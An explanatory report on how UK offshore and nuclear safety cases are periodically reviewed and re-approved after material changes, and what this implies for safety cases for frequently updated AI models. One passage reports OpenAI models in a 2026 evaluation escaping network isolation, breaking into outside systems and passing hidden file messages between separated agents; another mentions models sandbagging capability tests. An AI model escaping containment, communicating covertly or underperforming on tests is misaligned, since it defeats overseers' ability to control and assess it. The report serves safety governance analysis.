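# Periodic safety reviews and approval of material changes: offshore and nuclear precedents for frequently updated AI models

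## What is a safety case, and how does it go out of date?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies that run offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants in Britain write them, and an offshore installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted its case. The company must then re-examine the whole case after a fixed number of years (a periodic review), and must seek approval again before making any change that alters the basis for that acceptance (a material change). Since 2024, AI researchers and developers have been borrowing the safety case for their most capable models. Unlike an oil platform, these models change every few weeks as their developers update them.

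*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the safety case to 1965, when Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method. Carmakers, hospitals and owners of high-rise buildings have since taken it up. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which the paper quotes, a safety case must give a compelling demonstration of safety "for a given application in a given operating environment". A sound argument about one use in one place may therefore be worthless for another.

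### A small example

Suppose a company runs a gas platform with 80 people on board. The compressor module, which contains high-pressure gas, is next to the living quarters. The top claim in the platform's safety case is that people in the quarters are acceptably safe from a gas fire in the module. Two other claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| If gas leaks, the shutdown system cuts off the supply before a large cloud forms | Monthly tests of the gas detectors; measured closing times of the valves | The module holds no more gas than its designers allowed for |
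| If gas burns anyway, the firewall protects the quarters until everyone has left | A furnace test in which the wall lasted 60 minutes; drills in which 80 people reached the lifeboats in 25 | Nobody has cut openings in the wall; no more than 80 people are on board; a real gas fire is no fiercer than the furnace |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these pieces. For the second claim, it is mostly subtraction. The wall lasts 60 minutes and evacuation takes 25, which leaves 35 minutes for anything that goes wrong. Neither the furnace report nor the drill records cover both the wall and the evacuation, so someone has to combine them and write down what must be true for the calculation to be valid.

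### Piper Alpha

Offshore safety cases exist because of the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform and killed 167 men. Work was under way on a pump for condensate, the light liquid that separates from natural gas. According to JPT's *Process Safety Thirty Years After Piper Alpha Disaster*, it would not have happened if the crew had positively isolated the pump, for instance with a spade, a solid plate that blocks the pipe.

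The government set up a public inquiry within days under the judge Lord Cullen and published his report on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen made 106 recommendations, and *Implementation of Lord Cullen's research and development recommendations* confirms that the government accepted them all. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* identifies the key one as requiring the operator or owner of every fixed and mobile installation in UK waters to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive for acceptance. The law calls that company the duty holder. Regulations followed in 1992. JPT explains that they require the duty holder to show that it has recognised the hazards and reduced the risk to people on board to as low as is reasonably practicable. The duty holder chooses how to meet that goal.

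In a 1982 article, the criminologist John Braithwaite had called such an arrangement enforced self-regulation, in which the company writes its own safety rules and the state approves and enforces them. According to a chapter of *Regulatory Theory*, business has a significant part in it, but the state keeps the central role in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement.

### How an accepted case goes out of date

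A safety case can be sound when it is accepted and wrong a few years later. The most obvious reason is that the system has changed. For example, the company may install a second compressor, so that the module holds more gas than its designers allowed for. The old valve tests are then little help in predicting the gas cloud that would form in a leak. A contractor may also drill through the firewall to run a cable.

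Sometimes the equipment stays the same but its use or surroundings change. Suppose the company takes on more maintenance work and adds bunks, 20 at a time, until 140 people live on board. If the lifeboats fill at the same rate as in the drills, evacuation now takes about 44 minutes, leaving 16 of the original 35 spare minutes. Each batch of bunks added only about six minutes. This is cumulative change, a series of changes that are each too small to need approval but together alter the risk significantly.

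A safety case can also go out of date because of new knowledge, even if the platform and its use stay the same. For example, a laboratory might aim a jet of burning gas at a wall of the same make and find that the wall fails after 30 minutes, because the jet is harsher than the even heat of a furnace. The platform is as dangerous as it was the day before, but the furnace assumption was always wrong. With 80 people on board, the company would still have five minutes to spare. With 140, it is 14 minutes short. The case could have held with either the extra bunks or the laboratory result alone, but it fails with both.

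The two legal duties deal with these failures differently. A change trigger requires the duty holder to send the regulator a revised case before making a material change. This works well for the second compressor, because somebody has to order the machine and sign for it. It does nothing about the cable hole if nobody recorded the hole. It is also weak against the bunks, because nobody ever proposed going from 80 people to 140. A newly published laboratory result doesn't activate the trigger either, because nobody on the platform has changed anything.

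A periodic review falls due on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has reported a change. UK offshore installations must have one at least every five years, and nuclear plants normally have one every ten. The duty holder goes back through the whole case, which on the imaginary platform means walking the length of the firewall, counting the people on board and reading the recent fire research. But a laboratory result that appears a month after one review could go unused until the next, unless the duty holder routinely acts on new findings as they arrive.

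Reviews also guard against the risk that people stop reading the safety case. Feakins and colleagues recall an old complaint among safety engineers about "safety case shelf-ware". They insist that a safety case is a through-life document, started when development begins and maintained until the system goes out of service.

### The parts of an AI system that change

A large AI model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by adjusting these weights repeatedly until its output is close to what they want.

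A checkpoint is a saved version of the model's weights. Developers save many during training and release successive ones as updates, so a customer may be using a different file in June than in May. An engineer on an offshore platform can at least inspect a new compressor, but one who compares two checkpoints sees billions of slightly different numbers and cannot tell just by comparing them what the newer model will do differently.

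A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further, perhaps on a hospital's discharge letters so that it writes in the same form. The original developer or someone else may do this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats fine-tuning as part of development, along with design, training and the application of safeguards, but its definition of a developer excludes other firms that build products on the model. An offshore installation always has a duty holder, whereas it is much less clear who would have that role for a customer's fine-tune.

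Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions, repeated attempts or other models to work with. A language model alone turns text into more text, but scaffolding lets it search the web, run programs and work on a task for hours without any change to its weights. OpenAI had 10,000 agents (models that act through scaffolding) work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company cites such unusually large setups as one reason for strict controls during research.

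Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model. They include input and output filters, limits on access, monitoring, and refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so further training for an unrelated purpose may disrupt it. Filters and monitors are separate from the model and stay the same when its weights change, but they may work less well with the new model than with the old one.

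A new checkpoint or fine-tune is therefore a change to the system, like the second compressor. A change in the model's surroundings can matter as much, even if its weights stay the same. When OpenAI moves a model from sealed research machines into everyday use by its staff, the model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in the danger, according to 日本時事新聞.

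The same report shows how new knowledge can make a safety case out of date. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, an outside AI company. The models got online through an internal service for fetching software packages, where agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart also left files as messages to one another. The weakness existed before any model found it. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone cannot contain a highly capable model, which weakens any earlier argument that a test was safe because the machines were isolated.

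### Safety cases for AI

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines an AI safety case as a structured argument that one AI system is safe in one setting, such as training or deployment. It has the same parts as the safety case in the platform example. In the AISI post *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues call for a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. In their scheme, a writer sends the case to a red team, which looks for flaws in it, and then to a decision-maker. Either can send it back.

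They expect safety cases to be most useful, for now, in decisions inside companies. In one of their examples, an incident team finds a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) on social media and checks the safety case to see whether the existing safeguards already cover it. This is a sensible way to handle new knowledge, but it leaves out the central step in Cullen's recommendation, because no outside body has to accept the case before the system runs.

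The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it is too weak to do the harm in question. In 2024, AISI thought this argument was enough for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the necessary abilities and tests could show this. It warned that much more capable models might need different arguments and evidence.

A safety case that relies on a model being too weak to cause harm can go out of date quickly. OpenAI at first judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own risk framework. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, reported that after more evidence and further evaluations, OpenAI now believed Astra did meet that level. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended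 systems and without step-by-step human direction. Astra's weights may also have changed between the two judgements, because OpenAI was still preparing the model for release. Any safety case for Astra that covers cyberattacks has to rest on its safeguards, which requires different evidence, such as a well-motivated red team's failure to break them.

Nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a frontier model, as Buhl and colleagues say. Their list of open problems starts with how to word the top claim. They also ask how far test results generalise, and whether future models might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. For now, researchers produce sketches, which are best guesses at the argument for one particular system, and templates for others to fill in.

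Developers have nonetheless written the idea into their policies. AISI noted in 2024 that Anthropic's sketch of policies for more capable models included "affirmative cases", and that one of Google DeepMind's deployment protection levels was a safety case tested by a red team. Under the Anthropic wording in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a case should identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

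Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, argue that most work on AI safety cases justifies a model only at the point of deployment, on the ground that the developer looked for problems and found none. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, which tests can confirm but not replace. The criticism seems fair for much of the early work, although Buhl and colleagues describe a developer who works on an evolving case throughout development.

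OpenAI has since called for the argument to be made earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls a safety case "an aspirational north star" and concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The company was still working on a framework to codify these practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published seven weeks later, describes layers of safeguards from training through to public release, and 日本時事新聞 reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

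## What makes an offshore operator review its safety case or seek approval again?

A British offshore operator must review its safety case every five years and whenever the regulator tells it to, and it must get approval for material changes. It makes other updates on its own authority, and it does not have to resubmit the whole safety case just because it is old.

These duties come from *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which cover the seas around Great Britain. The regulator for oil and gas is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), acting jointly with a government minister. Under the Regulations, the "current safety case" is the accepted version plus every later revision, including revisions that took effect without the regulator's acceptance.

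### The five-year review

Regulation 23 requires the duty holder to review the case thoroughly within five years of its first acceptance, and at least every five years after that. The duty holder must send the regulator a summary with the results within 28 days of finishing each review, and keep a copy of the summary with the case on the installation.

A thorough review is meant to give the company, its workers and the regulator some confidence that the safety case "continues to be fundamentally sound", according to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*. HSE's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019) describes for inspectors what a good review involves. The reviewers check whether the basic assumptions of the case still hold. They look at measured corrosion rates, closure tests on emergency valves, safety systems that the crew has bypassed for long periods, and temporary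 repairs with no permanent fix scheduled. They also compare the installation with current practice for new ones and read the research, safety alerts and accident reports published since the last review.

Some of this would help with the imaginary gas platform, where the company added bunks 20 at a time. HSE suggests that reviewers have records of changes on the installation over the past five years, along with earlier revisions to the case that were not material. A reviewer with those records would see all the batches of bunks together. HSE's checklist also includes the number of people on board, under both fire risk and evacuation.

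HSE wants the review team, or at least its leader, to be independent of the staff who routinely revise the safety case. The operator can use employees from elsewhere in the company or hire a consultant. It must consult the workers' safety representatives. Its summary of the review should list the new standards and knowledge the team considered and what difference they made.

The regulator has a small role. According to HSE's guide, it "does not formally accept thorough reviews nor does it assess them". It acknowledges receipt of the summary and considers it when deciding what to inspect. Inspectors may then examine how the company ran the review and score it from 10 (exemplary) to 60 (unacceptable), and the worst scores point towards an enforcement notice or prosecution. But the platform can keep operating without any decision on the review. A careless review with a fluent summary might go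 undetected for years if no inspector followed it up.

The regulator, HSE, can also direct a company to review its safety case early. It is most likely to do this if it is concerned that the case does not match the situation on the installation, or that the company is not managing safety as the case describes.

A material change does not postpone the five-year thorough review. Suppose the regulator first accepts the gas platform's case in March 2020 and accepts a revision for the second compressor in March 2023. HSE says it assesses only the parts of the case that cover the change, so it may not reassess the lifeboats in 2023. The thorough review is still due by March 2025. If every accepted revision moved the deadline to five years later, a company that made a material change every four years would never have to review its whole case.

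### Getting a material change accepted

Regulation 24 requires the duty holder to revise its safety case "when appropriate", which includes whenever there is a material change to the installation. The duty holder must send the regulator a version with the proposed revisions clearly marked at least three months before it intends to make them. The regulator can allow a shorter period. The minimum is six weeks if the revisions relate to a combined operation, in which work on one installation could affect the risk on another. The revisions have no effect until the regulator accepts them, even if the three months have passed.

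HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, written for inspectors under the previous rules, says that HSE aims to finish within the three months but has no legal obligation to do so, which means it can take longer. To reduce delay, the guidance allowed the company to start building a major modification before acceptance, as long as it did not operate the installation with the modification in use. The company could also submit all the major changes it already knew about together and specify when each would come into operation.

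One operator complained that the three-month wait prevents quick decisions, according to HSE's review of the evidence on the 2015 rules, *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019). Three months is an inconvenience for a compressor that takes a year to order and install, but an AI developer that released a new checkpoint every month would have about three waiting at any time.

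According to HSE's guidance, acceptance means that the document contains the required information and makes a reasoned case for health and safety. It does not mean that the installation is safe. Inspectors take "demonstrate" to mean "show" rather than "prove", and they accept a case based on what the company has written, without verifying it. HSE checks whether the platform matches the document in later inspections.

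### Which changes are material?

Under HSE's official guidance on the 2015 Regulations, a change is probably material if it alters the grounds on which the regulator accepted the safety case. *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, from the trade body Offshore Energies UK, quotes this test and HSE's explanation of it. The test covers changes to the basis on which the company makes decisions about controlling risk, and changes that make the company reconsider whether its measures against major hazards are adequate. A management reorganisation can qualify, as can new equipment. The Regulations count computer programs among the parts of an installation that can be critical to safety, so a software change could qualify too.

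The second compressor on the gas platform is an easy case because it breaks an assumption behind the argument about gas leaks. Replacing a worn valve with an identical one leaves that argument unchanged. The extra bunks are harder to judge. The first batch uses up only a few of the spare minutes, so a reasonable manager might decide that the basis for acceptance has not changed. The manager could decide the same about the second and third batches, unless somebody compares the total number of people with the original 80.

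OEUK offers worked examples to help with such judgements. Each gives a default answer on whether the change is material ("Yes", "Likely", "Possible", "Unlikely" or "No"), then lists factors that could move the answer up or down. The guidance covers only production installations, and OEUK intends it to make discussions between operator and regulator easier. The duty holder still makes the decision, although OEUK encourages companies to consult HSE. A weakness of this arrangement is that a company can avoid the three-month wait by classing a change as immaterial.

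The law specifies whether a few kinds of change are material. Moving a production installation to a new location or converting it to another use always is, while work on a well never is. Well work can be dangerous, as in 2010, when an explosion during drilling destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig and killed 11 people, but it has its own, faster procedure. The company notifies the regulator and may start after a fixed period if the regulator does not object. Companies often ask when a notification will be approved. HSE's *Understanding offshore oil and gas wells notifications* says this is because they don't realise that notification is not part of a consent process.

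| Change | What the company sends | When it may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Revision that is not material | Nothing in advance | When the company decides |
| Material change | The case with revisions marked, at least three months ahead | When the regulator has accepted the revisions |
| Combined operation already covered by the case | A notification, at least 21 days ahead | After that period, unless the regulator objects |
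| Well operation | A notification, at least 21 days ahead (10 for some work without drilling) | After that period, unless the regulator objects |

The regulator can shorten any of these periods. If the details of a well operation change materially after notification, the company must consult an independent well examiner and tell the regulator as soon as practicable.

### Orders from the regulator and urgent action

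Under regulation 25, the regulator can itself direct the duty holder to revise its safety case on particular matters. It must explain why each revision is necessary and allow at least 28 days to submit the revisions. If it does not accept them, it may suspend the whole case, and the installation must then stop operating until the regulator lifts the suspension. Regulation 26 separately prohibits operation once the regulator has told the duty holder that the measures in its case are insufficient to prevent a major accident or limit its consequences.

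These powers matter most for new knowledge, such as the laboratory test on the firewall. A company that knew of the result should revise its case without being told, because the Regulations require revision "when appropriate". If it did nothing, the regulator could order it to deal with the result without waiting for the next five-year review. Thompson and Taylor (2018) write in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that after acceptance the regulator can comment only on material changes and on an operator's failure to comply with its own case. That reading seems too narrow, given regulation 25.

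Sometimes a company has to act before it can revise its safety case. Regulation 28 makes it an offence not to follow the procedures in the current case that may affect safety. The company has a defence if it can prove that following the procedure was not in the best interests of people's health and safety, and that there was too little time to revise the case. For example, if the procedure is for workers to leave by the east stairs and those stairs are full of smoke, the manager can send people west and justify it afterwards. Because the company must prove both points, the defence is not a general permission to improvise.

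Under Regulation 29, if an activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the duty holder must reduce the risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, if necessary by stopping the activity. It must notify the regulator immediately afterwards, and within 24 hours at most. This reverses the order for a material change, where the paperwork comes first. In the surveys that Burger reports, one inspector commented that the rule was "not really understood", and a company said that it had led to many more reports of leaks that posed no major hazard.

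### Why the UK dropped three-yearly resubmission

The first offshore safety case rules, made in 1992, required companies to resubmit a case for acceptance every three years, as the law firm CMS explains in *New Safety Case Regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry*. New regulations, made in 2005 and in force from April 2006, replaced this with one case for the whole life of the installation. They also introduced the five-year thorough review and gave HSE the power to direct reviews and to suspend a case. The 2015 Regulations kept this structure.

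HSE wanted to cut unnecessary work for companies and itself, and to make the safety case more useful to the people running the installation. It also wanted to move staff from assessing documents to inspecting platforms. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) illustrates the saving with a production installation that operates for 25 years.

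| Type of safety case submitted | 1992 rules | 2005 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 0 |
| Start of operation | 1 | 1 |
| Three-yearly update | 6 | 0 |
| Material change | 4 | 4 |
| Combined operation | 3 | 0 |
| Abandonment or dismantling | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 6 |

HSE's figures assume four material changes and three combined operations in the 25 years under either set of rules. Updates exactly every three years would total eight. HSE counts six because it assumes that the company submits two of its material changes together with updates, and that a material change at any other time restarts the three-year cycle. HSE presents the table as an illustration, and real platforms would vary.

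Six of the ten submissions the reform removed were three-yearly updates, and the rest were design and combined-operation cases. The reform did not reduce submissions for material changes. Some of the other paperwork also remains, because companies now send notifications for new designs and combined operations. Over 25 years they would also carry out at least four thorough reviews and send in the summaries, which the table leaves out. HSE mainly gave up assessing and accepting whole documents at fixed intervals.

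The table also shows that HSE expected an installation to undergo only four material changes in 25 years, or about one every six years. At that rate, a three-month assessment of each is manageable, and a five-year review may cover only one accepted change, along with many smaller ones.

HSE concluded in 2020 that the reform had met its objectives, including the transfer of staff to inspection. On whether the reform made platforms safer, HSE wrote only that one could argue that more inspection helps. It said that inspectors who spend more time on site and less on documents help to prevent a culture of "paper safety". This reasoning is plausible, but it is not based on accident figures from before and after 2005.

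### What people in the industry think

In June and July 2019, HSE asked companies, safety representatives and its own inspectors whether a safety case is the most effective way to manage major accident hazards offshore. Burger reports that 20 of 21 industry respondents agreed, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors. The one person who disagreed, from a company that operates production installations, wrote that a company's entire safety management system controls the hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read".

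These samples are small and measure opinion, not accidents. About 72 duty holders had moved to the 2015 rules, but only 19 of the survey responses came from self-identified duty holders, and one organisation had answered twice. HSE reached the companies through their trade associations. Many respondents wrote safety cases or inspected against them, so they had a professional stake in the system. The question was about safety cases in general, so the answers are not evidence that a five-year review is better than a three-year resubmission.

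### What a rewrite costs

The move to the 2015 rules gives a rough idea of what it costs to rewrite a safety case in full. Between July 2015 and July 2018, companies revised the cases for 320 installations and submitted them for assessment. Burger puts the one-off cost to the companies at about £43 million, assuming £140,000 for each of 221 production installations and £120,000 for each of 99 others, such as mobile drilling rigs. The regulator charged another £2.6 million for its assessments, or about £8,100 per installation.

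That is an average of roughly £142,000 per installation, of which only about 6% was the regulator's charges. HSE had expected a higher total of £66 million for 386 installations, before charges. Some companies rewrote their cases completely while others changed only what the new rules required, so a complete rewrite may have cost more than the average. The average also includes the cost of new duties that have little to do with reviewing an old case, such as writing a corporate policy on preventing major accidents.

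Burger reports that during the transition, inspectors had to read and assess the whole document when a company had not marked its changes. Inspectors therefore need a reliable record of what has changed if they are to assess only the changed parts. Some companies complained that inspectors reviewed sections outside the scope of the new requirements, and that different inspectors wanted different levels of detail.

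### Cases that are too long to use

By 2018, many safety cases had become very long. Thompson and Taylor, two safety-case consultants in Aberdeen, describe documents of 800 to 1,000 pages. At a 2019 HSE workshop, someone from the production side of the industry also spoke of 1,000-page cases. A safety representative told HSE that the safety case had become "almost impenetrable by size and complexity for the workers". One company wrote that each new requirement made its case harder to maintain and use, and took resources away from genuine safety improvements.

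Thompson and Taylor blame the requirement that a safety case be self-contained. A specialist in each technical field assesses the document and needs a different kind of detail. On protection against excess pressure alone, a specialist might want to know the types of relief valve, the alarm and trip settings, the size of each valve opening and the calculations behind it. The rules also grew from 17 regulations in 1992 to 41 in 2015. Some of the legislation a case must address covers lavatories and rest rooms, which have little to do with major accidents.

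The consultants want to keep the safety case regime but shorten the safety case itself. It would focus on the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents, and would state the standard each item must meet and how the company checks it. The rest could stay in linked databases. They also suggest a "light" version for the workforce. They oppose a standard template because they think it could turn the work into box-ticking.

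HSE defends the lifetime case as an improvement. It calls the case a "living document" and says companies came to see it as more than an academic exercise to satisfy the regulator. Burger gave little weight to the comment that few people read the case, because the other responses were so positive, and concluded that the system was still fit for purpose. His evidence review found no opportunities at the time to reduce the burden on business. Owners of mobile rigs told HSE that the 2015 rules had renewed attention to safety cases and removed some complacency.

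Fewer submissions save time for companies and inspectors, but they do not resolve the complaint about length, because a 1,000-page document is still hard to read. Length matters particularly for the change trigger, because the manager who orders 20 more bunks can only recognise a material change if he or she knows that the evacuation argument assumes 80 people on board. If that assumption is on page 640 of a document that only specialists open, the company may add the bunks without asking whether the change is material.

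### Australia keeps the regulator's decision

Australia still requires a form of the resubmission that Britain dropped. Every five years, the operator of an offshore facility must submit a revised safety case to the national regulator, NOPSEMA, which decides whether to accept it. A British company may receive only an acknowledgement of the summary it sends in. For a facility with a 25-year life, the Australian rule means about four further acceptance decisions, at years 5, 10, 15 and 20. This involves more of the assessment work that HSE wanted to avoid in 2005.

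Australia's offshore safety regulations also list more of the reasons for revising a case between those dates. Under regulation 2.30 of the 2009 version, an operator must submit a revised case if it proposes a modification that the existing case does not adequately address, or a significant change to its safety management system. It must also do so if the activities at the facility will differ from those the case describes.

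An Australian operator must also submit a revision if the technical knowledge behind its safety case is so out of date that the case is no longer adequate. The laboratory result about the firewall could meet this test on its own, even though nobody had altered the gas platform. In Britain the same result should also lead to a revision, but only through the general duty to revise "when appropriate", the five-year review or an order from the regulator. The Australian wording makes it harder for a company to argue that it has nothing to submit because it changed nothing.

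Regulation 2.30 also covers cumulative change. The operator must revise its case if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a series of proposed modifications would together significantly change the overall risk of a major accident. This rule is meant for problems like the bunks, where no single step looks important. It works only if the company keeps a running total and compares it with the risk in the accepted case, because a manager who sees one batch at a time can't judge the combined effect of the series.

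The loss of a safety-critical control calls for similar treatment. Suppose the pump that supplies the platform's fire hoses breaks down and the operator decides not to replace it. Nobody has added anything to the platform, but the accepted safety case relies on a pump that no longer works. The operator has to restore the protection or submit a revised case showing that the risk is still acceptable without it. Until then, it may have to stop the work that made the pump necessary.

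### Onshore chemical sites

The EU's Seveso Directive covers chemical plants and large fuel depots on land. It requires operators of the most hazardous sites to review their safety reports at least every five years and update them where necessary. They must also do so after a major accident at the site, or when new facts or technical knowledge, including lessons from near misses, justify it. Britain has similar duties under its Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations. Ireland's rules have the same name, and *Guidance on Significant Modifications*, from its Health and Safety Authority (HSA), explains the duty that applies to changes. Before a modification that could have significant consequences for major accident hazards, the operator must review its safety report, update it if necessary and notify the authority. The authorities examine these reports and can prohibit a site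 from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient, but the operator does not need the formal acceptance required for an offshore installation.

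## What does a ten-yearly nuclear review add to day-to-day regulation?

In a ten-yearly review, called a periodic safety review (PSR), the operator of a nuclear plant must compare the whole plant with the standards expected of a new one. Day-to-day regulation seldom requires this, because inspectors mostly check that the operator is following its existing safety case.

Day-to-day regulation is already demanding. British operators shut their reactors down at set intervals to inspect and test them, and may restart only with the consent of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). According to the *Universal Registration Document 2020* of EDF, the French company that runs the reactors, the interval is normally three years for advanced gas-cooled reactors, a British design, and 18 months for Sizewell B, the country's only pressurised water reactor. ONR also inspects the sites between shutdowns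 and must agree to the more significant modifications. A periodic safety review is worth doing only if it finds things that this regulation misses.

### Where the ten years come from

Every British nuclear site licence has the same standard conditions. Licence Condition 15, which ONR's *LC 15* reproduces for inspectors, requires the licensee to set up and follow a proper system for regularly reviewing its safety cases. It also allows ONR to order the licensee to review particular matters by a particular date, although ONR rarely uses this power.

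In *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022), ONR tells its inspectors to expect a full review about every ten years, but the condition doesn't mention that interval, and ONR concedes that it is not an explicit statutory requirement. An operator may hold a review early, and in exceptional cases may persuade ONR to accept a longer gap. European Union law is firmer, as a 2014 directive requires member states to make licence holders reassess each nuclear installation at least every ten years. The reassessment must take account of ageing, operating experience, recent research and developments in international standards.

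The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, recommends the same ten-year interval in its 2013 guide, SSG-25. The agency is revising the guide, and the draft, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, explains that within ten years, safety standards and scientific knowledge are likely to change, parts will age, small modifications will add up and experienced staff will leave. A longer gap could delay the discovery of important problems, and the people who remember the previous review might have left. These are sensible reasons to set a limit, but the IAEA gives no calculation to show that ten years is better than seven or 12.

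ONR expects operators to carry out interim reviews every one to three years, which should at least check the combined effect of recent modifications. An operator can reuse the results in its ten-yearly review, but it still has to hold that review, because a series of separate checks is unlikely to show that the plant as a whole will be safe for another ten years.

### From scope to decision

The operator carries out the review and is responsible for it. Before starting, it agrees with the regulator on the scope, the standards and a cut-off date for new information. The reviewers ignore anything that appears later, so that all the teams assess the same version of the plant. The IAEA's draft allows three years for the whole process, and normally less for a plant that has been through it before.

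Several teams then work in parallel. The IAEA divides the subject into 14 safety factors:

| Group | Safety factors |
|---|---|
| The plant | Design; actual condition of equipment; proof that equipment works in the conditions it may face; ageing |
| Safety analysis | Analysis of specified accidents; estimates of accident probability; hazards such as fire, flood and earthquake |
| Performance and experience | The plant's own safety record; lessons from elsewhere |
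| Management | Organisation and safety culture; operating limits and procedures; human factors; emergency planning |
| Environment | Radiological impact |

An operator may divide the work differently if it leaves nothing out. Britain's third round of reviews followed the IAEA's structure closely and focused on whether the company's normal arrangements keep the plant safe, according to ONR's report on the Heysham 2 and Torness stations.

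For each factor, the team checks the plant against its own documents and against current codes and practice. A pump may match its 1980s drawings and still be worse than a new one. ONR expects people to walk round the plant as part of the check, in case the documents describe equipment that no longer exists. The team records strengths as well as gaps.

The operator next considers all the findings together. Two gaps that are tolerable separately may be dangerous in combination, like the extra bunks and the new fire research on the imaginary gas platform. The operator ranks the gaps by importance to safety and looks for improvements that would address several at once.

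The operator of an old plant must make the improvements towards modern standards that are reasonably practicable and justify leaving out the rest. ONR accepts three main arguments for leaving one out: the change is physically impossible, its cost and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the benefit, or the plant is about to close. For example, an operator can decline to build a new cooling system that would take four years if the reactor has only three years left. But it must have guaranteed the closing date, for instance in a letter to ONR. Without a guarantee, it must assume at least ten more years of operation when it weighs costs against benefits.

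The operator normally submits its review a year before ONR's decision date. It should complete the improvements by that date, or within two years afterwards unless it has a strong case for taking longer. In its report, the operator must also judge whether the plant is fit to operate until the next review. ONR may assess the report in detail, lightly or not at all, depending on the hazard and how much has changed. If the operator finds something that seriously compromises safety, it must act immediately and may have to stop the reactor.

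### Sizewell B and modern standards

A ten-yearly review compares the plant with current standards. Reviews triggered only by proposed modifications cannot replace this comparison, because standards can change substantially while nobody proposes to modify the plant.

The latest review of Sizewell B, which began generating in 1995, shows why the comparison matters and how an operator can avoid it. EDF started the review in 2021 and submitted it in January 2024. The review found 42 problems that were significant for safety and 295 minor ones, but none serious enough to need fixing before ONR's decision. EDF concluded that the station was safe to operate until 2035.

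ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025) combined the findings of specialists in 15 subjects. Twelve judged the review adequate, but those in accident analysis, internal hazards and external hazards did not. EDF argued that its accident analysis, which dated from the start of operation about 30 years earlier, was still essentially fit for purpose, and that its previous reviews had considered the standards in force at the time. ONR's inspector found too little evidence that EDF had considered current standards.

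One missing comparison concerned large or early releases of radioactivity. Regulators now expect operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" such releases, which means making them physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. EDF argued that the existing safety case met the intent of this standard, but had not checked its argument against the international guidance. The inspector asked it to do so and to look for practicable improvements.

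ONR also found that EDF had still not completed some of the safety-significant improvements from the previous review, ten years after ONR gave its decision on that review in January 2015. EDF replied that the remaining risk needed no immediate response and was lower than in 2015. ONR accepted that the station could keep running, but planned a special inspection of EDF's progress by January 2028.

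In January 2025, ONR required EDF to redo two of the review's reports, in a decision letter that was also an enforcement letter. Until EDF resubmits them, ONR will not endorse the claim that Sizewell B is fit to run until 2035. But the inspectors found no immediate safety concern, and the reactor did not have to shut down. They found fault with the review, and the specialist in accident analysis had not assessed the safety case itself, so the verdict does not show that the plant is dangerous.

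The review's timing was another weakness. Its cut-off was April 2021, almost four years before ONR's decision. EDF had also left the in-depth examination of Sizewell B's safety case to the end of the ten years, whereas it holds interim reviews at its gas-cooled stations. Interim reviews do not guarantee quality, though, because ONR had already found some of the same shortcomings in EDF's submissions for those stations.

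### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

Hunterston B in Scotland and Hinkley Point B in Somerset were sister stations with two gas-cooled reactors each. Each Hunterston core had about 3,000 graphite fuel bricks, held together by keys that fitted into slots called keyways. Control rods slid through channels in the graphite to shut the reactor down. Years of radiation shrink the bricks until cracks start at the bottom of the keyways. If enough bricks crack, the channels could bend and block the rods, particularly in an earthquake.

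A review in the 2000s cleared Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B in principle to operate until January 2017. According to World Nuclear News' *Safety reviews complete for Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B*, the regulator called an adequate review a necessary basis for ten more years of operation but "in no way sufficient". Operation still depended on examining important components at every inspection.

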